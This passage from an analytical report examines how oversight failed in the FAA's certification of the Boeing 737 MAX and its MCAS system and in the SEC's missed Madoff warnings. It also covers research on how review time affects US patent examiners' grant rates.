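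In 2012, during the first design stage, Boeing considered a dedicated cockpit warning for an MCAS failure but folded the function into an existing alert. That year a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found that four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew of this result, and found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to report the result, but any of the four could have done so, and Boeing's engineers could have redesigned the system in response.

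In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. They warned in the minutes that presenting it as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". One authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the House investigators had no evidence that he or she reported it to the FAA.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. It had kept the review of the flight controls for itself, so it still reviewed MCAS despite the plan to play the system down, though the plan probably affected how much attention MCAS got. Boeing's list of 12 significant changes to the aircraft included MCAS under the eleventh, "system revisions".

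Boeing then had to estimate how dangerous an MCAS malfunction would be, and it rated a false activation as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail surface keeps moving when it should not. Pilots already train for that failure, so Boeing assumed they would recognize an MCAS malfunction and respond with the same checklist. The FAA accepted this reasoning. According to the Special Committee, both Boeing and the FAA flew the aircraft with MCAS working and with it inoperative. FAA rules did not require them to test it for combinations of mechanical and human failure, such as a bad sensor and a slow response from the crew. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed the system as safety-critical, and the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged to Congress in May 2019 that this was a mistake. The FAA's own engineers had their best chance to intervene at this step, because they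 were still responsible for the flight controls and could have asked for a test with a false signal.

The MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack (AOA), its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015 an authorized representative at Boeing asked colleagues whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not deal with the 2016 concerns properly. The representative did not take them to the FAA, and it was unclear how he or she should have done so. The Special Committee later recommended that the FAA explain how and when its specialists and ODA members may talk directly about technical concerns.

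In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed so that the aircraft would meet FAA requirements on how it behaves near a stall. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

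Leverkuhn and Teal could have told those officials before the request went in. The officials could also have asked whether the design had changed. Others at the FAA may have known more, because flight testing continued until February 2017 and the agency's pilots may have flown the stronger version. But the FAA group that evaluates pilot training belongs to a different branch from the engineers who review designs. The Special Committee found no guarantee that this group would hear of late design changes, and the House investigators blamed poor communication between FAA offices more generally.

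The FAA also delegated certification of the flight controls to Boeing, after several years of design review, according to the Special Committee. The committee did not say when this happened. It also said that the FAA kept design approval of the system to the end, which is hard to reconcile with delegation. If the FAA delegated certification after March 2016, Boeing's employees may have certified a more powerful system than the one FAA engineers had studied.

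The FAA issued the amended type certificate on March 8, 2017. Boeing then delivered most MAX aircraft with a faulty warning light, which was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The light was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to supply it in working order. Boeing knew about the fault and kept delivering the aircraft. An authorized representative also knew, in 2017 and 2018, and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had clearly breached the requirement, but the FAA had not held it accountable by September 2020.

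According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Oversight Agency Faults FAA on 737 MAX Certification*, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the Lion Air crash. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after that crash. The FAA grounded it on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

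### Pressure inside Boeing and the FAA

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, when certification work on the MAX was at its peak. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and trying to keep to a schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator". Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from one part of its testing of the aircraft's electronics. It also turned down an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the measured speed, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators. An authorized representative therefore had to raise problems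 with an employer that had strong reasons to avoid delay.

The Special Committee listed anonymous reporting tools, training and the legal separation between an ODA unit and the company's business side as safeguards, and concluded that delegation was "well controlled". Its description of the safeguards is probably accurate, but Boeing's survey is better evidence of how well they worked. The FAA later settled two cases alleging undue pressure on ODA members or interference with them, with Boeing agreeing to a $1.21 million settlement, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

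The House committee reported that several career officials had documented cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe or contrary to the rules, and their managers sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. Managers may sometimes be right to overrule an engineer, and these accounts come mainly from the engineers' side. But a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in early 2020 suggests that frustration was widespread. Of those who responded, 49 percent believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43 percent thought it delegated too much to industry, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues don't report problems.

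The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing to regulatory capture. That explanation fits the treatment of the overruled specialists reasonably well, if managers did act at Boeing's request and against the evidence. It is less convincing for MCAS. Boeing's employees chose their words carefully because they expected the FAA to demand more work if it saw MCAS as new. They would have had little reason to be careful if they had thought the agency would approve anything.

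### What the inquiries concluded

The inquiries largely agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. The House committee considered this damning, because an aircraft model that complied with the rules had crashed twice in five months. The Special Committee, however, found good-faith efforts on both sides, called the certification system effective, and warned that radical change could endanger the safety record of US aviation. Deaths per 100 million passengers on airlines had fallen from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

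That record is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the MAX because the figures describe US aviation and both crashes happened abroad. The figures also reflect air traffic control, maintenance, pilot training and everything else that keeps flying safe, so they cannot show that delegation works. The panel's mandate excluded any technical evaluation of the aircraft or its software. The panel could therefore report that the FAA had followed its usual procedure in accepting Boeing's assumptions, but not whether the FAA should have accepted them.

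The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) took a position between the two. In its February 2021 report, AV2021020, it found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Such a misunderstanding could arise even if Boeing and the FAA both followed the procedure. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, highlighted the OIG's finding that conflicts of interest could arise because the same Boeing engineer could work on a design and then approve it on the FAA's behalf. AIN also reported the OIG's finding that the FAA did not direct its oversight of ODAs towards the greatest risks. The OIG concluded that "much work remains", as Gates (2021) noted in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA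 oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters.

The Special Committee had already given some of this advice. It had urged the FAA to act on recommendations for risk-based oversight of delegation, and cited Inspector General reports going back to 2011. A timeline that the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published before its main findings also shows that the OIG, the FAA and Boeing were all identifying problems with the ODA programme during the MAX's certification. The FAA therefore had some warning that its supervision was weak, though not that MCAS was dangerous.

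Investigators for the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee were also highly critical, concluding that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests while deciding whether to let the grounded MAX fly again, when it was under intense public scrutiny and knew exactly which system to examine. The investigation began with whistleblowers, as did much of the House inquiry's evidence, but it suggests that the FAA's reliance on Boeing did not result simply from overlooking MCAS the first time.

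### Would more FAA staff have helped?

Boeing did not share the most alarming evidence with the FAA, so even twice as many FAA engineers would not have seen the simulator result or the 2013 minutes. The officials who approved the change to the manual would still not have known about the redesign unless someone told them. A duty to disclose would have helped more than extra engineers, and so would representatives who felt safe calling the FAA.

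Concealment explains only part of what happened. The sensor arrangement was part of a design the FAA reviewed for several years. A Boeing representative saw the weakness, so an FAA engineer with similar skills and enough time could plausibly have seen it too. The FAA could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, fed it a false sensor reading and timed their responses. That test would have required specialists in how people and machines interact, and someone with the authority to insist on it despite Boeing's schedule. With more staff, the FAA might also have tracked design changes between offices or kept the review of the flight controls to the end.

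The Special Committee thought the FAA's funding might be too low, and said the agency needed people who understood whole systems as well as specialists in single technical fields. It also reported that certification experts believed engineers lose touch with new technology once they work for the regulator. If the experts are right, a single round of hiring would help only for a short time, and the FAA would have to keep retraining or replacing its engineers.

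The staff shortage explains the extent of the FAA's delegation better than it explains why the checks on MCAS failed. Boeing employees with the right expertise had looked at the system and had doubts, but they did not share them outside the company. The overruled specialists worked for the FAA and had already spoken up, and their managers would have ignored advice from additional colleagues too.

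### What the FAA took back and what it returned

In November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects. Boeing kept its other powers under the ODA. The FAA had taken back the final check on each finished aircraft, although the fault in the MAX had been in its design.

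The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. It also gives the FAA a say in who joins an aircraft designer's ODA unit and allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on the unit's members. Section 103 ordered an outside review of ODAs at makers of large aircraft, which produced the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The disclosure rule responds most directly to what went wrong with MCAS, but it still depends on someone at the company recognizing important information and passing it on.

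In August 2023, FAA officials tried to return the authority to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the Inspector General found that the officials had no objective criteria for doing this, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 rested on three inspections. The plan stopped after a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

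This accident came from a production fault, not from the certification of the design. The aircraft was nearly new, and FAA inspectors were issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate at the time, but their final check had not caught the fault. That does not make the check useless, but it suggests that the end of the production line is a poor place to look for earlier mistakes.

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. From September 29 that year, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité*, 2026). In July 2026, the FAA announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing resumed issuing all certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20 (Walsh, *FAA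 Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). The FAA said its inspectors would spend more of their time looking for problems earlier in production.

Alternating weeks was a better test than three inspections because the same factory was producing aircraft for both sets of inspectors. The test was still limited, since the FAA's announcement gave no figures and Boeing knew throughout that the result would decide whether it got its powers back. Similar findings could also mean either that both sides were equally thorough or that both missed the same things.

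Boeing can again confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, but it cannot approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own. The change was therefore also narrower than headlines such as AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) might suggest.

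## The Securities and Exchange Commission's missed Madoff warnings

Bernard Madoff did not need a regulator's approval for his trades, whereas oil companies needed permission to drill and Boeing needed it to sell an aircraft. Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm in New York and also a secretive business that invested other people's money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, would find out what he was doing only if it chose to investigate.

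Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business. It responded with three examinations and two investigations, none of which found the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008 to what the authorities described as a swindle of more than $50 billion, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

The SEC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general, H. David Kotz, to find out what had gone wrong. Staff at the SEC Office of Inspector General searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people for *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (OIG-509). Kotz summarized the report for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). He also hired specialists from FTI Consulting, who repeated parts of the SEC's work for the office's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations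 of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

### Why one outside request would have been enough

In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones and calls it profit. He needs convincing account statements but no real investments, and he can continue until investors want to withdraw more than he has. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and limited his gains and losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Real trades of this kind leave records that the trader does not control. Each trade has another party, and a central depository, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), records how many shares each brokerage firm holds. Anyone who asked the DTC for the holdings of Madoff's firm on a single day could have compared them with his clients' statements and seen that the shares were missing.

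The FTI team took statements from Kingate, a feeder fund (one that collects investors' money and passes it to another manager), and compared the trades they listed for March 10 to 15, 2005, with those that Madoff's firm had officially cleared and settled. It also compared a feeder fund's supposed shareholdings on one day in January 2005 with the DTC's records. The team concluded that an examiner who had done the same would have found a serious warning sign, and that further questions would probably have exposed the scheme or at least the fictitious trades. The team already knew about the fraud, which made the search easier, but the SEC could have asked for the same records at the time, and some of its staff knew which ones to request.

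### The first warning, in 1992

The first complaint concerned an unregistered investment company that offered "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high, steady returns. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme. The agency sued two Florida accountants, accusing them of raising $441 million by selling unregistered securities, according to a news report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *SEC Skipped Normal Inspection of Madoff Hedge Fund* (2008).

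Staff learned that all the money had gone to Madoff, who made every investment decision and claimed years of profits without a loss. They made sure the customers got their money back but did not investigate where it came from. Kotz pointed out that Madoff could have taken it from other clients.

The SEC also examined Madoff's firm that year. The examiners wanted the DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of the DTC. Kotz thought a direct request to the DTC would have had an "excellent chance" of exposing the fraud 16 years before it collapsed.

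### Markopolos writes to Boston

Harry Markopolos, who worked for Rampart Investment Management, had concluded that Madoff's results were impossible. He sent his analysis to the SEC in May 2000 and again in March 2001. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the Boston office forwarded the second version to the New York regional office, which decided not to investigate one day after receiving it.

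Two articles that May raised similar doubts. One reported that experts wondered why nobody could match Madoff's returns using his strategy, and the other quoted a former investor who thought it "a bit naïve" to take the strategy at face value. The New York office did not reconsider. Madoff had not needed to mislead anyone, because nobody had questioned him yet.

### Two examinations at the same time

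In May 2003 a respected hedge fund manager told the SEC that he doubted Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. The fund manager also said that nobody could reproduce the strategy and that its returns had not been correlated with the stock market for over ten years. An SEC manager later said the complaint described "indicia of a Ponzi scheme". The complaint went to the Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE) in Washington, which was slow to start and did most of its work in 2004.

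In April 2004, New York examiners on a routine visit to another firm found emails in which its employees discussed their own investment with Madoff. *How they failed to catch Madoff* (Stewart, 2011) identifies the firm as Renaissance, a hedge fund company. In one email, an employee explained step by step why Madoff had to be misrepresenting his options trading. The employee wrote that the exchanges did not handle enough options for him to be trading there, and that it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to take the other side privately. The examiners understood that the emails raised doubts about "whether Madoff is trading at all". The New York office opened its own examination and carried out most of it in 2005.

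Both teams were relatively inexperienced, and one had no branch chief. Both looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just ahead of a customer's order, even though complaints suggested that there were no trades at all. Senator Christopher Dodd blamed supervisors who told staff to look only for kinds of fraud they understood, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify the Bernard* (2010).

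Each team caught Madoff contradicting himself. Examiners either ignored the contradictions or asked him to explain them and accepted his answers, even when they seemed implausible. Both teams also discovered that his little-known investment business was earning significantly more than his famous trading firm, but nobody treated this as a concern. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them that its colleagues already had the information it was requesting.

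The Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulatory body, for independent trading data. It never sent the letter because examiners thought the data would take too long to review. The FTI specialists believed the data would have been enough to reveal the scheme.

The New York office came closer to discovering the fraud. Madoff had named a financial institution that he said cleared his trades, and an assistant director wrote to ask it about trading for certain feeder funds. The institution replied that Madoff's account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. The examiners could also have questioned the feeder funds, some of which the SEC regulated, but they feared legal liability.

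### The 2005 submission

In October 2005 Markopolos sent the SEC a third version of his analysis, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". He listed about 30 red flags, including Madoff's smooth returns and unrealistic volume of options trading, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The Washington Times (2009) reported that he later told Congress he had needed four hours to see through Madoff's figures. An anonymous investor also wrote to the SEC that month, describing a secretive firm and a suspected "scheme on a massive scale". The investor had withdrawn more than $5 million.

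Markopolos's complaint went to the New York enforcement staff, who can take firms to court, whereas examiners mainly inspect them. The staff doubted him almost from the start and turned down his offers of further evidence. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own investors. When they questioned Madoff, they accepted his evasive and contradictory testimony as plausible.

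SEC staff did try to check with outsiders. They asked the NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date and were told he had not. An investor whose strategy depended on options should have held some, but the staff took no further steps. One of the attorneys also tried several times to get documents from the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of Madoff's trades. Staff drafted a letter, then decided not to send it. Kotz concluded that any of these inquiries would have uncovered the fraud if the staff had completed it.

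In December 2006, while the case was open, a "concerned citizen" warned the SEC that Madoff's firm had mixed more than $10 billion belonging to a dead client with its own funds. The same person wrote again in March 2008, adding that Madoff kept two sets of records. By then the enforcement staff had prepared to close the case. On November 20, 2007, Simona Suh, an attorney on the investigation, had sent a draft closing memo to her supervisor, Meaghan Cheung. Cheung replied five minutes later that she would say Madoff "did not fully disclose" information to the examiners, rather than that he "misrepresented" it. The emails between Suh and Cheung (2007) show that Suh made the change within 15 minutes. The edit made a lie to examiners look like an omission, though the draft had already recommended closing the case. Cheung's side later argued that her team was well qualified and had acted appropriately.

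The investigation's one practical result was that Madoff had to register as an investment adviser in 2006. According to Naked Capitalism, former officials said the SEC tried to examine newly registered advisers within a year. The agency did not examine Madoff's advisory business before he confessed.

### How the reviews went wrong

Inexperience did the most damage. The FTI team found that examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm supposedly executed, cleared and settled its trades. An examiner who does not know that a depository has a record of every settled trade will not think to ask for it, and may not see why it matters that a clearing firm reports no activity. Kotz proposed remedies including training in how trades settle and a rule that people with relevant experience should review a tip before anyone dismisses it.

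Information also got lost when cases changed hands. The Boston office thought Markopolos's second submission was worth forwarding, but the New York office dismissed it in a day. The two examination teams duplicated each other's work, and an assistant director kept the most important letter of the 2005 examination from the people conducting it. Kotz found that OCIE had not properly logged the examinations in its tracking system. Doing so might have revealed the overlap.

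Competing projects also interrupted examinations. Kotz wanted examiners to go back and finish an examination after managers had moved them to a more urgent project. The Washington team had never written a closing report that addressed the hedge fund manager's allegations. No formal policy required one at the time, so an examination could lapse unfinished.

Madoff's standing seems to have affected how staff weighed the evidence, though this is harder to prove. He had served on SEC advisory committees and industry boards, and he knew SEC officials socially. Senator Richard Shelby read OIG-509 as showing that staff deferred more to Madoff than to the people who reported him, even though Madoff had repeatedly misled the staff. The examiners' fear of contacting his clients also suggests that his standing influenced them. Kotz recommended that managers expressly support examiners who need to question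 a firm's customers.

Staff were also slow to begin formal work. The New York office declined to investigate in 2001 and opened the later investigation on January 4, 2006, more than two months after Markopolos's third submission. Kotz proposed that the agency regularly check whether staff were opening preliminary inquiries when they should, and that staff properly examine new complaints that arrive when a case is about to close.

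### Was the SEC too poor to catch him?

Of the three shortages that can weaken a regulator, a lack of expertise best explains this case. The SEC had the legal authority to demand the records, although some examiners doubted how far their powers went. A shortage of staff time explains little. The agency had enough people to examine Madoff twice at the same time, and one of the skipped checks required only a letter that staff had already written. The Washington team said it had no time to review the NASD's data, but a sample would have been enough. The FTI team ran one of its tests using trading records for six stocks over a few days.

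Private investors had already worked out that something was wrong. Kotz found that numerous firms had looked into Madoff's business and decided not to invest. They saw the same warning signs as the SEC and lacked its power to demand documents, but they had more market experience than its examiners and their own money at risk.

The strongest evidence for a shortage of staff time is that the SEC never examined Madoff after he registered. The former officials quoted by Naked Capitalism said that the agency tried to examine each adviser at least once every five years, so most firms would go unexamined in any given year even if it met that target. But as a new registrant, Madoff was supposed to be near the front of the queue, and the enforcement staff already had a file on him.

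In *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi*, Khuzami and Walsh (2009), who ran the agency's enforcement and examination divisions, gave a list of causes that began with expertise, training and supervision and ended with insufficient resources. They were asking Congress for a larger budget, so they had a reason to mention resources. Shelby said at the same hearing that more money would not be enough, because the SEC was making poor use of what it had.

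In *The SEC and the Madoff Scandal*, Langevoort (2009) offered a way to reconcile these views. He compared several accounts of the failure, including OIG-509, and considered explanations such as incompetence, laziness and the "revolving door" between the SEC and the firms it regulates. He thought the deeper cause was the agency's "relative poverty", which he traced to politics. In his view, that poverty leads to habits of thought and action that leave too much unnoticed.

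If Langevoort is right, a lack of money could have mattered even though the skipped checks were cheap. Examiners who always have too many files may learn to keep each review narrow and to stop asking once they get an answer, even when a case plainly deserves more. Poorly funded agencies also find it harder to hire people who have worked in the markets. But almost any careless decision could be blamed on poor funding, and a single case cannot show whether a richer SEC would have had better habits. Changes in the number of bank examiners provide a better test. Langevoort's account plausibly explains why the SEC was short of expertise, but it does not excuse the assistant director who received the crucial reply and ignored it.

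Markopolos blamed regulatory capture, telling a House subcommittee in February 2009 that the SEC was "captive to the industry it regulates" and afraid to bring big cases against prominent people, according to WBUR's *Madoff Tipster Harry Markopolos Assails SEC* (2009). Kotz looked for signs of improper influence and found none. He found no evidence that senior officials had interfered with the staff's work, or that the examinations were affected by SEC official Eric Swanson's romantic relationship with Madoff's niece, whom Swanson later married.

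A milder version of the argument still holds. Senator Charles Grassley complained of a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", which is close to Kwak's idea that regulators favour people they look up to. But several of the people the SEC ignored also worked in finance, including Markopolos, the hedge fund manager and the people who wrote the Renaissance emails. The staff seem to have sided with the industry's most eminent member against his less famous colleagues more than with the industry against outsiders. Their lack of expertise probably made them more deferential, since people who cannot judge an argument are more likely to rely on the reputation of whoever is making it.

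### Closing a file as a form of approval

At the Minerals Management Service and the FAA, officials who deferred to firms ended up signing approvals. Madoff had no application pending, so his business could continue unless the SEC acted. Staff deferred to him by narrowing their questions and then closing their inquiries. This failure was less visible than a bad permit because it left no document in which an official declared the business sound, and no backlog of frustrated applicants showed that the agency was overstretched.

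Kotz found that investors who were unsure about Madoff were reassured that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. Madoff encouraged this by mentioning the examinations to hesitant clients. The SEC's reviews therefore did some harm beyond missing the fraud, because they helped him raise money.

### Reforms, and a smaller SEC

The FTI review made 37 recommendations, and OCIE agreed to all of them. Examiners would have to verify a sample of a firm's transactions with an independent third party, and would get direct access to self-regulatory bodies' databases to do so. Staff would assess tips within 30 days and begin any resulting examination within 60. Half of OCIE's staff were to earn an industry qualification within three years.

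Of these changes, the requirement for outside verification addresses the Madoff failure most directly. It is also cheap, and an examiner can follow it without first suspecting the right kind of fraud. However, it cannot ensure that someone reads the reply properly, and two of the SEC's inquiries failed at that step.

The enforcement division created five specialized units, including one for investment advisers and funds, and set out to cut its management by 40 percent and move those managers to front-line investigations. It also planned a new office to handle the hundreds of thousands of tips the SEC received each year. OCIE advertised six jobs for examiners with industry experience and got more than 380 applications, though Khuzami and Walsh acknowledged that the weak job market helped. The number of applications suggests that the SEC could find market expertise when it had jobs to fill,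 at least just after a financial crisis.

The SEC's headcount has fallen by 18 percent since 2024, to roughly 4,000, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. The law firm Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) reported that the enforcement division lost about 15 percent of its staff after the change of administration in 2025, and that the SEC brought just over 90 actions against investment advisers and their representatives in fiscal 2025, down from more than 130 the year before. Sidley thought the staff losses were probably one reason for the drop, but noted that the number of cases often falls when a new administration takes over.

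Examinations are likely to become less frequent too. According to another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2025), the SEC asked Congress in May 2025 for significantly fewer staff in all its major divisions for fiscal 2026 and predicted that it would examine a much smaller share of advisers and brokers. The National Law Review reported that the agency still plans to give priority to newly registered advisers and those it has never examined. Under that policy, Madoff would have been near the top of the list in 2006.

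Morgan Lewis' *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026) predicts that the remaining examiners will work off-site more and rely more on data. This could save time without weakening oversight if the data come from depositories, exchanges and trading partners. If examiners instead work mainly from files the adviser sends them, they will be relying on the firm they are examining, as the 1992 team did when it got its DTC records from Madoff.

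## Patent examiners and bank supervisors: what less time and fewer staff do

Investigators studied the Minerals Management Service, the FAA and the SEC closely because something had already gone badly wrong. The investigators' records can show how a particular check failed, but they are a poor guide to how often short-staffed regulators fail. The engineer who handled the Macondo permits dealt with many other wells under the same pressure, but no national inquiry examined the wells that stayed intact.

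Statisticians call this a selection problem. Someone who interviewed only drivers who had crashed would meet plenty of tired people, but could not say how much tiredness adds to the risk without knowing how many tired drivers got home safely. A single bad outcome may not even show that anybody made a mistake. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out that a prudent bank can fail through bad luck after its supervisors have done everything right, and called it "nearly impossible to draw inference from an individual event".

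Comparing well-staffed and badly staffed oversight can also mislead, because regulators send more people to the firms that worry them, so the most closely watched firms will often have the worst records. Researchers need a change in time or staff that was unrelated to how risky the firms were. Economists have found such changes in promotions at the US patent office and in a bank supervisor's move from Arkansas to Texas.

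### Patent examiners with half the time

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether the invention qualifies. Among other things, it must be new and not obvious from what people already knew. The examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application. In that time she reads it, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writes her objections and deals with the applicant's replies.

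An inventor gets no patent until an examiner acts, but the examiner bears the burden of proof and must grant the patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it. Granting is also less work, because a notice of approval needs almost no justification.

The patent office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application according to the technical field and her grade on the federal General Schedule (GS) pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, presumably because experienced examiners should work faster. The office has barely changed these allowances since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010.

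Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the promotions to measure the effect of less time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner before and after promotion, so that examiners who had always been lenient would not distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not start to receive better inventions. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether the applicant was a large organization and whether it had already filed in Europe and Japan, neither of which an examiner can alter, and found that these did not change much with promotion.

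The grant rate, however, rose at every step. The last two columns of the table give the increase in percentage points over the same examiner's rate at GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours in a simple field (compound tools) | Hours in a complex field (artificial intelligence) | Increase in grant rate | Increase after allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
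| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with authority to sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68 percent of all applications in the sample, so an increase of 10 to 19 percentage points is large. The increase appeared in all 37 technical fields that Frakes and Wasserman examined separately, although in a few the grant rate fell at first.

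Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 55 percent of the prior art cited in the patents they issued, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for years of service. This share is a crude measure of effort, and it covers only applications that succeeded.

The reasons examiners give for rejections are stronger evidence. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than any other kind of objection. Obviousness made up 45 percent of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 5 percentage points over the same promotions.

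To test whether the extra patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman studied inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Of the US patents in this group, 44 percent succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents issued by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those issued by GS-7 examiners. If average quality falls when examiners grant more patents, the added patents must be worse than average. This does not prove that they were legally invalid, and the sample probably includes only inventions that firms value highly enough to patent on three continents.

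Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner as much review time as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### Lighter supervision, experience and fees

Besides changing an examiner's hours, promotion to either of the top two steps gives her the right to sign decisions without a supervisor, and she might get careless when nobody checks her work. Frakes and Wasserman replied that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't bring that right. They conceded that supervisors might informally check less closely at those stages too.

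The better evidence against lax supervision as the explanation is how grant rates changed between promotions. Examiners' grant rates jumped when they reached GS-14, then gradually fell, and by the ninth year in the grade were more than 5 percentage points below where they had started. For lax supervision to explain this, supervisors would have had to relax suddenly and then slowly become strict again. It is more likely that examiners gradually learned to find good objections in the time they had. The decline is also evidence against the idea that higher pay makes examiners lenient, because they continue to get raises within a grade. There is less evidence from the middle grades because few examiners stay in them for long.

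Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had earlier found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, according to a report on a talk by Wasserman on the patent-law blog Written Description (2014). Lemley and Sampat had no data on promotions. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted for promotions and hiring dates, they found that experience alone raised the grant rate for a few years and then lowered it.

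The office also has a financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman told the Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining, and that the agency relies heavily on fees it collects only when it grants a patent. This may well make the whole office more lenient, but it does not easily explain why an individual examiner changes when she is promoted, because the fees stay the same.

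Another objection is that, even if the findings are right, more time may not be worth the money. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quoted a critic who thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000, given how legal challenges to patents work. Lemley had argued in 2001 that longer reviews might not be worth the expense, since few patents reach a court and judges can cancel the bad ones that do. Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimated that the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries.

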